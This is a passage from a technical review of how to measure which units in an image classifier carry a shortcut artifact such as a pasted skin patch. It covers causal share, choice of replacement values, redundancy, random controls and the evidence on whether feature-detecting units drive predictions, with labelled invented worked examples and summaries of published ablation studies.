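As with attribution, the margin is a better output to measure than the probability, which hardly moves when the classifier is already confident.

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) defines a quantity of the same form as T for any concept. In its simplest test, a network had to classify images of a single bar as horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red but only 10% of the vertical ones. Even so, changing a bar's colour had no effect on the trained network's predictions. TCAV, a method based on correlations, still gave colour a score of 1.0. Goyal and colleagues note that their definition assumes one can change a concept and leave everything else alone. A pasted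 patch breaks this assumption because it also hides some skin, so a control like Nauta and colleagues' painted skin is useful.

In this invented example, five units feed a linear final layer with no added constant. The activations are averages over malignant lesions with and without an inserted patch, and d is again the unit's net weight towards "benign".

| Unit | Clean activation | Artifact activation | d | Mask overlap | Causal share |
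|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2.2 | +1.0 | 0.60 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.1 | 3.1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.6 | +2.0 | 0.30 | 1.2 |
| D | 2.0 | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.02 | 0 |
| E | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.05 | 0.8 |

The average margin is −2.0 on the clean images and 2.0 with a patch, so T is 4.0 and the patch changes the typical prediction from "malignant" to "benign". Because the layer is linear, each share is d times the change in activation, and the shares add up to T. Unit B responds most to the patch but has no influence on the margin. Unit E contributes to T because it pushes towards "malignant" and the patch partly suppresses it.

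### Why accuracy is a different target

Pruning studies usually measure how much a network's overall accuracy or loss changes when they remove a unit. This identifies units the network needs for its task, but those units may be unrelated to the artifact. In the example, zeroing D moves the average clean margin from −2.0 to +1.0, so the network now classifies a typical malignant lesion as benign even without a patch. Accuracy falls sharply, but T remains 4.0.

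The two measures can conflict. If the artifact predicts the right class on most test images, removing a unit that carries the shortcut may lower accuracy.

Worst-group accuracy is closer to the target, but it can still favour the wrong unit. Zeroing A lowers the margin on malignant lesions with a patch from 2.0 to −0.2, while zeroing C lowers it to −1.2. Both changes correct the typical error. Zeroing C moves the margin further past zero, but it also lowers the clean margin by 2.0, so most of its effect is a general shift towards "malignant". If C is equally active on benign lesions, zeroing it would misclassify any with a clean margin below 2.0 as malignant.

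An average over classes can also hide effects in different directions. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed units from a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Removing one unit cut overall accuracy by 25.4 percentage points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points. It is therefore worth computing T separately for benign and malignant lesions when testing a shortcut.

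### What to put in the unit's place

Removing a unit means replacing its output with a value that carries no information about the artifact. The usual choice is zero, but the replacement can also be the unit's mean over all images, its mean over clean images, or its value on the clean version of the same image. The last option can be used to measure a unit's effect but not to repair the classifier, because new images don't come with clean versions.

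If the unit feeds a linear final layer, this choice doesn't change the causal share. Any constant adds the same amount to the margin with and without the patch, so it cancels in T. It does change the margins themselves, as unit C shows:

| Value in place of C | Clean margin | Margin with patch | Artifact effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (C intact) | −2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Zero | −4.0 | −1.2 | 2.8 |
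| Mean over both sets, 1.3 | −1.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Clean mean, 1.0 | −2.0 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Artifact mean, 1.6 | −0.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

Using the clean mean leaves the average clean margin unchanged. Using the artifact mean reduces T just as much, but by treating every image as if it had a patch, so T needs to be reported together with the clean margin. For repairing a unit like C, the clean mean seems a better choice than zero, and it adds no computation when the network runs because one can add the constant to the next layer in advance.

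In earlier layers, the choice of replacement value can change the share itself. Suppose a later unit outputs max(0, b − a) and adds its output to the margin. Unit a is always 5, while unit b is 1 on clean images and 3 with a patch, so the later unit always outputs 0. Zeroing a makes it output 1 on clean images and 3 with a patch, which raises T by 2 and gives a share of −2. Replacing a with its mean or its clean value, both 5, changes nothing, so its share is 0.

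Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that replacing a unit's output can do damage in two ways: it deletes the information the unit carried, and it may "spoof" the later layers by feeding them misleading information. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that changes the model's predictions least. They tested this on attention heads and larger blocks in GPT-2 small, a language model, using sentences that it has to complete with the right name. For the median component, the best constant caused only 11.1% as much loss as zero did. Since both constants delete everything the component carries about the input, Li and Janson attribute the other 89% to spoofing.

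The nearest equivalent to using the clean version of an image is to replace a component's value with its value on a similar sentence with different names. The results of this replacement had a rank correlation of 0.590 with those from zeroing, 0.825 with those from using the mean, and 0.907 with those from using the best constant. So at least in the model tested, zeroing can rank components quite differently.

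Image classifiers may be different, because Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that fixing a unit at its mean did more damage than fixing it at zero. Their networks used ReLU, which makes zero a common output. If a unit outputs 10 on 5% of images and zero on the rest, its mean is 0.5, a value it never takes. This probably explains part of the extra damage, though Morcos and colleagues don't say so.

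*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that replacing a value with its mean deletes only what varies across the chosen images. Replacing a unit's value with its mean over clean images therefore removes its response to the patch and to differences between lesions, but keeps its ordinary level of activity. Another option is to use the unit's value on a randomly chosen clean image and average the results over many draws. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls this kind of replacement probably the most principled, because every value occurs naturally.

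### The distribution-shift objection

Forcing a unit to zero may put the network in a state that no real image produces, and the network's behaviour then might not show what the unit normally does. In the example with max(0, b − a), setting a to zero activates a later unit that outputs zero on every real image, and the share of −2 comes entirely from that later unit.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily an intervention can move activations outside their natural range. Suppose the natural activations of two units fill a disc of radius r. One image has activations (r, 0), at the right edge, and another has (0, r), at the top. Combining the first coordinate of the first image with the second coordinate of the second gives (r, r), which is about 1.4r from the centre and outside the disc. They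 prove that something similar can happen with nearly any shape. But they argue that leaving the natural range is often harmless, because later layers may ignore the difference. It is harmful if it activates pathways that the network doesn't normally use.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tried to measure how often such pathways produce misleading results. They planted hidden pathways, inactive on every test sentence, in four language models and ran about 1.4 million interventions. The distance between an altered activation and its nearest natural neighbours poorly predicted which interventions succeeded through a planted pathway. A better test was to rerun the model with every later neuron held within its natural range and measure how much of the effect disappeared.

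In the same test on models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and Pythia relied on unnatural activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one task, but only when the search for an intervention had to avoid the directions the model actually uses. These results are fairly reassuring, although the test often misses pathways in which each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual. The results also come from interventions other than zeroing single units in an image classifier. The test would still work there, since holding the later unit at zero in the example makes the share of −2 disappear.

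If the unit will be set to zero in the finished classifier, then zeroing it is the right experiment, even if the resulting state is unnatural, because the pruned network will be in that state on every image. The objection is stronger against the claim that the intact network uses the unit to respond to the patch. To test that claim, it is better to replace the unit's activation with its value on the clean image.

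The causal share also partly corrects for the general disruption of zeroing a unit, because it compares images with and without the artifact. If zeroing a unit shifts the margin equally on both, the shift cancels. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about language models. The paper compares the damage from zeroing equal numbers of units at the top and bottom of a ranking, on the grounds that any general disruption affects both groups. The disruption cancels only if it is about equal for both, and zeroing a unit whose activation averages 20 pushes a network further from its normal state than zeroing one that averages 0.2.

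A simple precaution is to repeat the measurement with a different replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also calls zero an arbitrary value, so it reruns its main experiments with means. If a unit has a large share under both zero and the clean mean, that large share is unlikely to be due to the choice of replacement.

### Removing several units

Removing units one at a time can miss a shortcut that the network stores twice. In the earlier example of two patch detectors whose combined contribution is capped at 1, each has a share of zero, although removing both lowers T by 1. Removing units one at a time can also count the same effect twice. If the later stage outputs max(0, a + b − 1) and the patch raises both units from 0 to 1, removing either unit removes the whole effect. Each unit then has a share of 1, so the shares add up to 2 although the whole effect is only 1.

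Comparing the sum of all the shares in a layer with T is therefore a quick check. If every path from the image to the output runs through the layer, a sum far below T suggests redundancy, and one far above T suggests units that work only together. A sum close to T is weaker evidence, because these two effects can offset each other.

Meyes and colleagues found redundancy even in a layer of 20 units. For one pair of units, the network classified more than half of the images of the digit 6 correctly after losing either unit but incorrectly after losing both. Training methods such as dropout, which switches off random units during training, may encourage this redundancy. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network could withstand dropout by copying the same information into several units.

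Testing every pair in a layer of 512 units would take 130,816 removals, and larger groups are out of reach. There are several cheaper options:

- **Cumulative removal.** Remove the units in the order of the ranking, without putting any back, and record T after each step. A good ranking makes T fall quickly.
- **Measuring again after each removal.** Remove the unit with the largest share, measure all the remaining units again, and repeat. Removing 20 of 512 units this way takes about 10,000 measurements. It reveals a backup unit once its partner is gone, but if both start with a share of zero, there is no reason to remove either.
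- **Inserting instead of removing.** Run the clean image, but set one unit to the value it has when the patch is present. In the capped example, each unit then raises the margin by 1, so this test finds both.

Redundancy also means that two different rankings can both be useful. Eswar and colleagues looked for units whose removal makes a language model refuse harmful requests. They found that the top 1% of units chosen by relevance propagation and by integrated gradients had an IoU of only 3% to 6%, yet zeroing either set produced refusals. So a set of units whose removal changes a behavior may not be the only mechanism behind it, or even the main one.

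### Controls and separate images

Zeroing 20 units will usually change T somewhat, whichever units they are, so the basic control is to zero the same number of random units and compare the change in T. If the units being tested come from several layers, the control should match how many come from each layer, since removing units from one layer may do more damage than removing them from another.

Eswar and colleagues ran a layer-matched control of this kind on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The unedited model refused 49% of hateful requests. Zeroing their chosen units raised this to 81%, while zeroing random sets with the same number of units in each layer lowered it to 27%, averaged over three sets. The effect of the chosen units therefore looks larger against the control (54 points) than against the unedited model (about 33 points), and both comparisons are worth reporting.

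Three random sets are too few for a strong test, because a chosen set that is no better than random has a one in four chance of beating all three. With 19 random sets, the chance falls to one in 20. For a classifier, it would make sense to match the random units to the chosen ones on average activation as well, because zeroing a very active unit causes more disruption.

A second kind of control uses a network trained without the shortcut. Penzel and Denzler blended coloured patches into ten melanoma images and measured how much the output changed at each step. The average change for ResNet18 was 0.0053 when half of the benign training images had patches, and 0.0006 when none did. The second figure shows how much of the response is due only to the presence of a strange object. Similarly, in *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained ten networks with an artificial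 microscope lens inserted into between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images. The networks relied on the lens more as its share increased. Any measure of the artifact effect should reproduce that pattern.

Rane and colleagues also show that, without insertion, the importance assigned to the lens can rise even though the network hasn't changed. They took the network that had never seen a lens and tested how well a simple classifier could detect the lens from its activations. As they strengthened the correlation between lens and melanoma in the test images from 0.30 to 0.94, the importance this method assigned to the lens rose to as much as 12% of the total.

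The images used to rank units should also be different from those used to test the ranking. Measured shares are noisy, so some units near the top of a list of 512 will be there by luck. Even if no unit had any effect, the largest measured share would be about three standard errors above zero, and this apparent effect would disappear on new images. It is also sensible to use different patches for the two steps, since the ranking may otherwise fit the colours or shapes of a few patches.

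With enough data, it may make little difference whether units are ranked on training or test images. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) compared the two rankings, using overall loss, and found a correlation of 95.67%. But a stable ranking can still be wrong. When Eswar and colleagues ranked units by mean activation, the order was almost the same with 8 text samples as with 128 (rank correlation 0.994). Yet zeroing the 30% of units ranked least important made the language model useless, with a perplexity of about 140,000, compared with 98 when they used integrated gradients to choose the units.

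### The measured ranking

Sorting units by causal share gives the measured ranking, the standard for judging scores that take less compute. The idea comes from work on making networks smaller. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) called this ranking the oracle in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*. They took a VGG-16 network trained to recognise 200 species of birds, removed each of its 4,224 convolutional units in turn, and recorded the change in loss. They tested units individually because finding the best set to remove would have meant trying up to 2^4224 combinations.

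To compare a cheap score with the oracle, they used Spearman's rank correlation:

S = 1 − 6 × Σk² / (N(N² − 1))

Here N is the number of units, and k is the difference between a unit's positions in the two rankings. S is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A random order gave 0.0, as expected.

Within layers, the size of gradient times activation had a correlation of 0.73 with the oracle for this network, compared with 0.56 for mean activation and 0.27 for the size of the weights. Across all layers, the gradient score's correlation was only 0.14, because its scale varies from layer to layer. Rescaling the scores within each layer raised this to 0.73, so scores from different layers need rescaling before being merged into one list.

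Molchanov and colleagues measured overall loss and wanted to remove the units that matter least, so these results do not show which score is best for finding a shortcut. Ranking units by the absolute change in loss gave them better accuracy than ranking by the signed change, even though removing some units lowered the loss. Pruning a shortcut has a different purpose and requires the sign, because a unit with a share of −2 should be kept.

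Later work questioned the oracle for networks that are retrained after pruning. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) reports a Kendall correlation of 0.046 between the gradient scores of the removed parameters and accuracy after retraining, which is indistinguishable from zero. Kendall's correlation compares how two rankings order each pair of items. Retraining lets the remaining units compensate for the removed ones, so a measured ranking mainly predicts the effect of pruning before retraining.

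Rank correlation gives the whole list equal weight, but pruning uses only the top. If 10 of 512 units carry the shortcut and the other 502 have shares near zero, the order of those 502 is mostly noise. A score could rank the right 10 first and still have a correlation close to zero. It is therefore better to also report T after removing the top few units.

### Four criteria applied to the five units

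In the example, the measured ranking is A, C, E, with B and D tied for last. The table compares it with four criteria, using zero as the replacement:

| Criterion | Order of units | First unit removed | Artifact effect afterwards | Change in clean margin | Rank correlation with causal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation difference | B, A, C, D, E | B | 4.0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Mask overlap | B, A, C, E, D | B | 4.0 | 0 | 0.21 |
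| Attribution on artifact images | C, A, B, E, D | C | 2.8 | −2.0 | 0.72 |
| Contrastive attribution | A, C, E, then B and D | A | 2.0 | −0.2 | 1 |

Because of the tie, B and D each get position 4.5, and the correlations are Pearson's correlation between the two sets of positions. (The formula with k² is exact only without ties, and would give 0.075 instead of 0.05 in the first row.)

Mean activation difference and mask overlap both rank B first because it is the clearest patch detector, but removing B does not reduce the artifact effect. Plain attribution has a much higher correlation but ranks C first. C contributes 3.2 to the margin on patch images, and 2.0 of that is present without the patch. Contrastive attribution subtracts this 2.0 and ranks A first. Removing A halves the artifact effect and does almost no harm on clean images.

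The gap narrows as more units are removed. After two removals, the artifact effect is 2.0 for activation differences and overlap, and 0.8 for both kinds of attribution. After three, it is zero for contrastive attribution and 0.8 for the other criteria. Someone who pruned three units and looked only at the final result could conclude that activation differences, overlap and plain attribution work equally well.

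The numbers are invented, and different ones could have made any of the first three criteria look better. Contrastive attribution does perfectly here because the final layer is linear, so a unit's contrastive score and its causal share both equal d times its change in activation. In earlier layers, the contrastive score only estimates the causal share, and the correlation can be well below 1.

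## Whether units that detect a feature drive the prediction

In the invented example, the unit that responded most strongly to the patch did not affect the margin. Researchers have argued since 2018 about how common such units are in real networks. Most of their experiments tested units that respond to a class or an ordinary object, so the results apply to artifacts only by analogy.

### The dispute over selective units

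Morcos and colleagues began the argument by giving every unit a selectivity index:

selectivity = (highest class mean − mean over other classes) / (highest class mean + mean over other classes)

The index ranges from 0 for a unit that is equally active on every class to 1 for a unit that is active on only one. A unit that averages 3 on one class and 1 on the rest scores 0.5. The index is a difference in mean activation divided by a measure of the unit's overall activity, so, like correlation, it doesn't depend on how large the unit's activations are.

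Morcos and colleagues zeroed units one at a time and recorded the effect on the test loss. In a small dense network that classifies handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage. In a 50-layer ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others. They concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance, and warned that studying highly selective units may be a misleading way to understand a network.

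The figure of −0.428 is weaker evidence than it looks because it pools the layers. Selectivity rises with depth, and removing early units does more damage than removing late ones, so pooling would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity and damage were unrelated within each layer. When Morcos and colleagues analysed the layers separately, the early ones accounted for most of the negative relationship and the later ones showed none. The result for later layers is more relevant here, since most searches for artifact units look there. Morcos and colleagues also point out that they measured selectivity for classes rather than features, so their result may not hold for a unit that detects a feature such as a coloured patch.

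### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. They zeroed each unit in AlexNet and ResNet18 models trained on ImageNet or on photographs of 365 kinds of scene, and recorded the change in accuracy for each class separately.

One unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on scenes from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 points and accuracy on "bedroom" by 15. Averaged over 365 classes, those two losses come to only 0.1 points, so they barely affect overall accuracy. For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points.

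Taking the worst of 365 classes inflates these figures somewhat, because some class will always do badly by chance. If removing a unit changed the result on a random 4% of images, half of them for the better, a typical class with 200 test images would gain or lose about 1.4 points, and the worst of the 365 would lose about 4. That is well below 23 but not so far below 10. Zhou and colleagues also ran a more convincing control by rotating the layer so that each new direction was a random mixture of units. Zeroing one of these directions did less damage to the worst-hit class than zeroing a real unit, so the class-specific information seems to be concentrated in units.

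Selectivity became a useful predictor when Zhou and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy for each unit's worst-hit class. Removing more selective units caused larger drops in that class, even though it caused smaller drops overall, as Morcos and colleagues had found. Zhou and colleagues therefore disagree with Morcos and colleagues only about which kind of damage matters. For pruning a shortcut, Zhou and colleagues' view fits better, with groups in place of classes. Malignant lesions with a patch make up 11% of Le and colleagues' ISIC test set, so a unit whose removal raised accuracy in that group by 23 points would raise average accuracy by only 2.5 points.

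Zhou and colleagues also tested overlap with a mask, scoring each unit by its highest IoU with any of about 1,200 concepts. Removing units with a higher IoU did more damage to the worst-hit class, but this damage was less strongly related to IoU than to class selectivity. They attribute this to concept-aligned units spreading their contribution over many classes, as a bed detector would. The total size of a unit's weights also predicted both overall and class-specific damage well, although it does not indicate what the unit detects.

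A second test asked whether one can predict which class a unit matters to most. Zhou and colleagues trained five copies of AlexNet from different starting points. They fitted a simple classifier to the units of three copies and tested it on the other two:

| Information about each unit | Worst-hit class predicted correctly | Units out of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| IoU with each concept | 38.67% | 198 |
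| Correlation with each class's predicted probability | 38.28% | 196 |
| Selectivity for each class | 38.08% | 195 |
| All three combined | 39.06% | 200 |

Concept alignment leads the other two by only two or three units, which could easily be due to chance, though Zhou and colleagues describe it as the best of the three. All three do far better than random guessing, which would be right about 0.3% of the time, so what a unit detects is evidence of where the network uses it. However, this test doesn't rank the units. It can establish that bed detectors matter for bedrooms, but not that the unit with the highest IoU for beds matters more than the one with the fifth highest.

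The damage from removing a single unit also depends on how the network was trained. When Zhou and colleagues trained with dropout on half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing any one of them did much less damage to the class it affected most. Fewer units in that layer matched a concept, and single units in the layer before it became more important. Two classifiers could therefore rely equally on a patch but differ a lot in how much any one patch detector matters.

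### Training networks to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argue that removing single units can't settle whether units that detect a feature drive the prediction. Removal tests a network that was trained with the unit present, and it can make a feature look unimportant when several units carry copies of it. Instead, they trained new networks with an extra term in the loss that penalised or rewarded the average selectivity index.

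For ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, cutting average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as with no penalty, and it fell below that level only when selectivity dropped further. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, down to about 25% at the strongest.

The penalty might only move selectivity from single units into combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the most selective combinations, and found that these had become less selective too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where the maximum hardly changed. Near the output, combinations of units still carried information about the class even when single units showed less of it.

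These results show that a network can work without highly selective units, but not that a trained network makes no use of the ones it has, which is what matters when repairing an existing classifier. They also suggest that a classifier could rely on a patch through many units that each respond to it weakly, in which case none of those units would stand out in a ranking by detection.

Leavitt and Morcos also describe two earlier results that suggest selective units can matter. Amjad and colleagues confirmed that removing single selective units does little harm, but when they removed units cumulatively, selectivity appeared beneficial. Ukita found that removing units selective for the orientation of edges did more damage than removing less selective ones. Orientation is a feature, not a class, so Ukita's result is closer to the case of an artifact detector, although an edge is much simpler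 than a patch or a lake.

### Units chosen by removal and labelled afterwards

A 2020 experiment by Bau and colleagues on a scene classifier is probably the best-known evidence that detectors drive predictions. The four units that mattered most for recognizing ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Zeroing the top 20 units cut accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% nearly to chance, while keeping those 20 and zeroing the other 492 in the layer left it at 77.7%. The pattern held for the other scenes. On average, zeroing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while zeroing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. The units were ranked on training images and the effect was tested on separate images, so luck in the ranking can't explain the result.

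However, they chose these units by removing each one and measuring the damage, and only then looked up what the units detect. The experiment therefore shows that important units tend to detect relevant objects, but pruning by IoU depends on the converse, that units which detect relevant objects tend to be important. Suppose that 30 of the 512 units detect snow, mountains, houses or trees, including the four most important units. A unit picked at random from the 30 would have only a 13% chance of being one of those four. A direct test would rank the units by IoU with snow, zero the top few and compare the damage with that from zeroing other units. Bau and colleagues do not report this test for the classifier.

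They do report one link between IoU and importance. For each unit, they counted the classes for which it was among the four most important. (With 365 classes and 512 units, the average is just under three.) Units that were important to more classes had a higher IoU with their best-matching concept than units that were important to one or none. This fits Zhou and colleagues' suggestion that concept detectors spread their contribution widely. It is also a reason for caution when pruning a classifier with many classes, since many other predictions may depend on the unit that best matches the artifact.

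In one experiment from the same paper, activation differences do identify units that the classifier uses. An adversarial attack makes the classifier give a wrong answer, such as "bedroom" for a ski resort, by changing the image too slightly for people to see. Over 1,000 attacked images, the units whose peak activation changed most were the ones whose removal most impaired recognition of the original class and the false one. Like inserting a patch, this method compares paired images, but the attack searches for changes that alter the output, so it naturally finds units that influence the output. Pasting in a patch involves no such search, and the patch may strongly activate units that the later layers don't use.

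### Removing trees from generated images

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) compared the two kinds of selection directly, but in an image generator rather than a classifier. Their generative adversarial network (GAN) turned random numbers into outdoor images of churches, and they looked for units whose removal would make the trees disappear.

One ranking used each unit's IoU with the trees that a segmentation model marked in the generated pictures. The other used the average causal effect, which is the area of trees with a set of units forced on, minus the area with the same units forced to zero. Because there are too many possible sets to test, the second method gave each unit a value between 0 and 1 for how strongly to intervene on it. It adjusted all the values together to maximise the causal effect, with a penalty that kept them small, and ranked the units by their final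 values.

Zeroing units in the causal order removed more of the trees than zeroing them in order of IoU, but the IoU ranking also worked fairly well. In the 2020 study, zeroing the 20 units with the highest IoU removed 53.3% of tree pixels over 10,000 pictures, while buildings stayed intact. The two rankings are not independent, because the causal search started from values proportional to each unit's IoU. A search from a different starting point might have found units that differed more from those with the highest IoU. The causal ranking also had an advantage because it was optimised for the effect that the comparison measured.

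Bau and colleagues also chose units by eye. They looked at the ten pictures that activated each unit most and picked 20 of the layer's 512 units that seemed to go with visible defects, which took about ten minutes. Zeroing these units reduced the pictures' distance from real photographs, on a standard measure, from 43.16 to 27.14, while zeroing 20 random units left it at 43.17. People preferred the repaired pictures to the originals 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the random units. The test used pictures on which the chosen units were highly active, so it shows the repair at its best, but the comparison with random units is good evidence that people can find influential units by what they appear to depict.

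As with the distorted churches earlier, the sizes of these effects do not carry over to a classifier, whose units respond to a picture instead of helping to draw it. A classifier unit's influence depends on later layers, which the mask does not measure. IoU is therefore closer to a measure of influence in a generator, and even there a causal search did better. The gap is probably wider in a classifier.

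Later layers can override a unit, and this should carry over to classifiers. When Bau and colleagues forced 20 door units on at a chosen place, a door appeared if the place was on a building, but not in the sky or on a tree. The units sent much the same signal each time, and the rest of the network determined whether it had any effect. A patch detector's signal could similarly affect the prediction for some lesions and not for others.

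### The "fishing" units in a satellite classifier

Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, report what looks like an extreme case of detection without use. Their method captions the images that activate a unit most, summarises the captions with a language model, and tests the candidate descriptions on generated images. They applied it to a ResNet-50 trained on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes of land cover, and then zeroed groups of units in the last block of layers:

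| Description of the units zeroed | Share of units | Average accuracy | Classes at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None zeroed | 0% | 95.26% | 0 of 10 |
| "Fishing" | 41.65% | 95.26% | 0 of 10 |
| "Pink" or "purple" | 29.74% | 24.33% | 6 of 10 |

Zeroing the fishing units left the accuracy of every class unchanged to two decimal places. Bai and colleagues rightly conclude that these units are irrelevant to the task, but they do not report whether the units were ever active on satellite images. The zeroed units made up 41.65% of the block's 2,048 units, or 853. Zeroing that many active units would almost certainly have changed at least a few predictions, so the fishing units most likely already output zero on these images.

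The label "fishing" may itself be a sign that these units output zero. The images used to describe the units included ImageNet photographs as well as satellite images. If a unit outputs zero on every image, all the images tie, and the software may simply return whichever come first in its list. The first class in ImageNet is the tench, a fish often photographed in the hands of the angler who caught it, so hundreds of silent units could all be described as "fishing". This is speculation, but it would explain why so many units in a land-cover classifier share such an odd label. Alternatively, the units may respond to real fishing scenes and stay silent on satellite images. In both cases, the test does not show that a network can detect something in its input and then ignore it. Reporting how often each unit's output was above zero on the test images would have settled whether the units were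 active.

The result for pink and purple is also hard to interpret. Bai and colleagues take the collapse in accuracy as evidence that six classes are spuriously correlated with these colours, but zeroing so many units might ruin any classifier. If the fishing units were inactive, the 609 pink and purple units were about half of those that could have been active. Bai and colleagues did not test the effect of zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen active units. Accuracy stayed at 88% for annual crops and 76% for rivers, so the damaged network may have been assigning most images to a few classes.

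Another test in the same paper does include a random control. It used a network that turns aerial photographs into lists of numbers, followed by a separate classifier for 27 types of land. Bai and colleagues zeroed the units whose descriptions did not resemble those of any other unit, which they regard as uninterpretable. They left the final classifier as it was, with an accuracy of 71.6% before any pruning:

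| Layer | Share zeroed | Accuracy, uninterpretable units zeroed | Accuracy, random units zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 51.0% | 45.0% |
| 2 | 50% | 49.5% | 47.0% |
| 3 | 27% | 70.5% | 66.6% |
| 4 | 51% | 56.0% | 49.5% |
| 5 | 57% | 60.5% | 56.0% |

Zeroing the uninterpretable units lowered performance less than zeroing random ones in every layer, so the units with clearer descriptions were somewhat more important. But zeroing the uninterpretable units still lowered performance by 11 to 22 points in four of the five layers. The network was using many units that had no clear description, and a search by description would have missed them.

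### Mean differences in a language model

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared a ranking of neurons by mean activation difference with two other rankings. They worked mainly with multilingual BERT and studied grammatical attributes such as tense, number and gender. For the first ranking, they averaged each neuron's activation for each value of an attribute, such as past and present, and added up the absolute differences between those averages. With two values, this sum is |Δ|. The other rankings come from probes, small classifiers trained to predict the attribute from the activations. One probe is linear and the other assumes that activations are normally distributed.

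The first test measured how well a probe could recover the attribute from only the top-ranked neurons. Across 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, the mean-difference ranking usually did worse than both the bell-curve and linear rankings. The bell-curve ranking was best for small sets of neurons, and the linear ranking was best for large sets.

Then they changed the top-ranked neurons and looked at the words the model predicted. This part covered only English, Spanish and French. The aim was to change the attribute and nothing else, for example to turn "makes" into "made". For each neuron, they used

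new activation = old activation + c × (mean for the target value − mean for the current value)

where c was 8 for the neuron at the top of the ranking and fell to 0 at the bottom. For Spanish gender in an early layer, changing 50 neurons from the mean-difference ranking produced the intended kind of change in 37% of predictions. The linear ranking managed 29% with 50 neurons, and the bell-curve ranking 25% with 80. In the nine settings that the main results table covers, the mean-difference ranking had the highest success rate in five and the linear ranking in four. The mean-difference ranking never needed more neurons than the others and usually needed fewer. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that it tends to select neurons the model uses, more so than the other two.

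The intervention favours the mean-difference ranking, which weakens that conclusion. The intervention shifts each neuron's activation in proportion to its mean difference, and the ranking puts the neurons with the largest mean differences first. With c = 8, a neuron with a difference of 2.0 shifts by 16, while one with a difference of 0.2 shifts by 1.6. Some of the ranking's advantage may therefore come from larger shifts, and a shift of eight times the natural difference can easily take activations outside their normal range. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, the mean-difference and linear rankings shared the lead.

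Zeroing does not have this bias, and the rankings showed no clear differences when neurons were zeroed. In some settings, zeroing neurons from the bottom of a ranking worked better than zeroing them from the top. Antverg and Belinkov could usually zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in the early layer without affecting the predictions. Zeroing the top 50 neurons for Spanish gender caused errors in only 1% of predictions, and none were the intended kind of error. Since pruning means zeroing, this result is the more relevant one for repairing a classifier, and it does not support the mean-difference ranking.

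The study provides good evidence that a model does not necessarily use the information its neurons contain. The bell-curve ranking was the best at finding a few neurons from which a probe could read the attribute, but generally the worst at finding neurons that changed the output.

### Detection as a shortlist

*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026), a more recent study of an image classifier, comes closer to testing whether the location of a unit's response indicates how much the classifier uses that unit. The researchers worked backwards from each unit to a pattern in a single photograph of a Birman cat, and scored the unit by how much of the pattern's energy fell on the cat's tail. They then used this ranking to zero units on all the Birman test images. With 70% of the units zeroed, the probability of the correct class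 was 0.61 when they removed the highest-scoring units first, 0.83 when they removed units in random order, and 0.88 when they removed the lowest-scoring units first.

Choosing units by where they focus therefore worked much better than choosing them at random. But a tail is part of the cat, so we would expect the classifier to use units that focus on it. A unit that focuses on an artifact might support the prediction, oppose it or have no effect. The network also still gave the right class a probability of 0.61 even without the 70% of units most focused on the tail, which suggests a lot of redundancy.

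Removing one unit may have little effect either because the model ignores the feature or because other units also carry it. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), removing a single unit that distinguishes grammatical words from content words changed a language model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount. The researchers attribute this to other units carrying the same feature, and recommend removing the feature from all of them at once. Only this joint removal can distinguish the two explanations.

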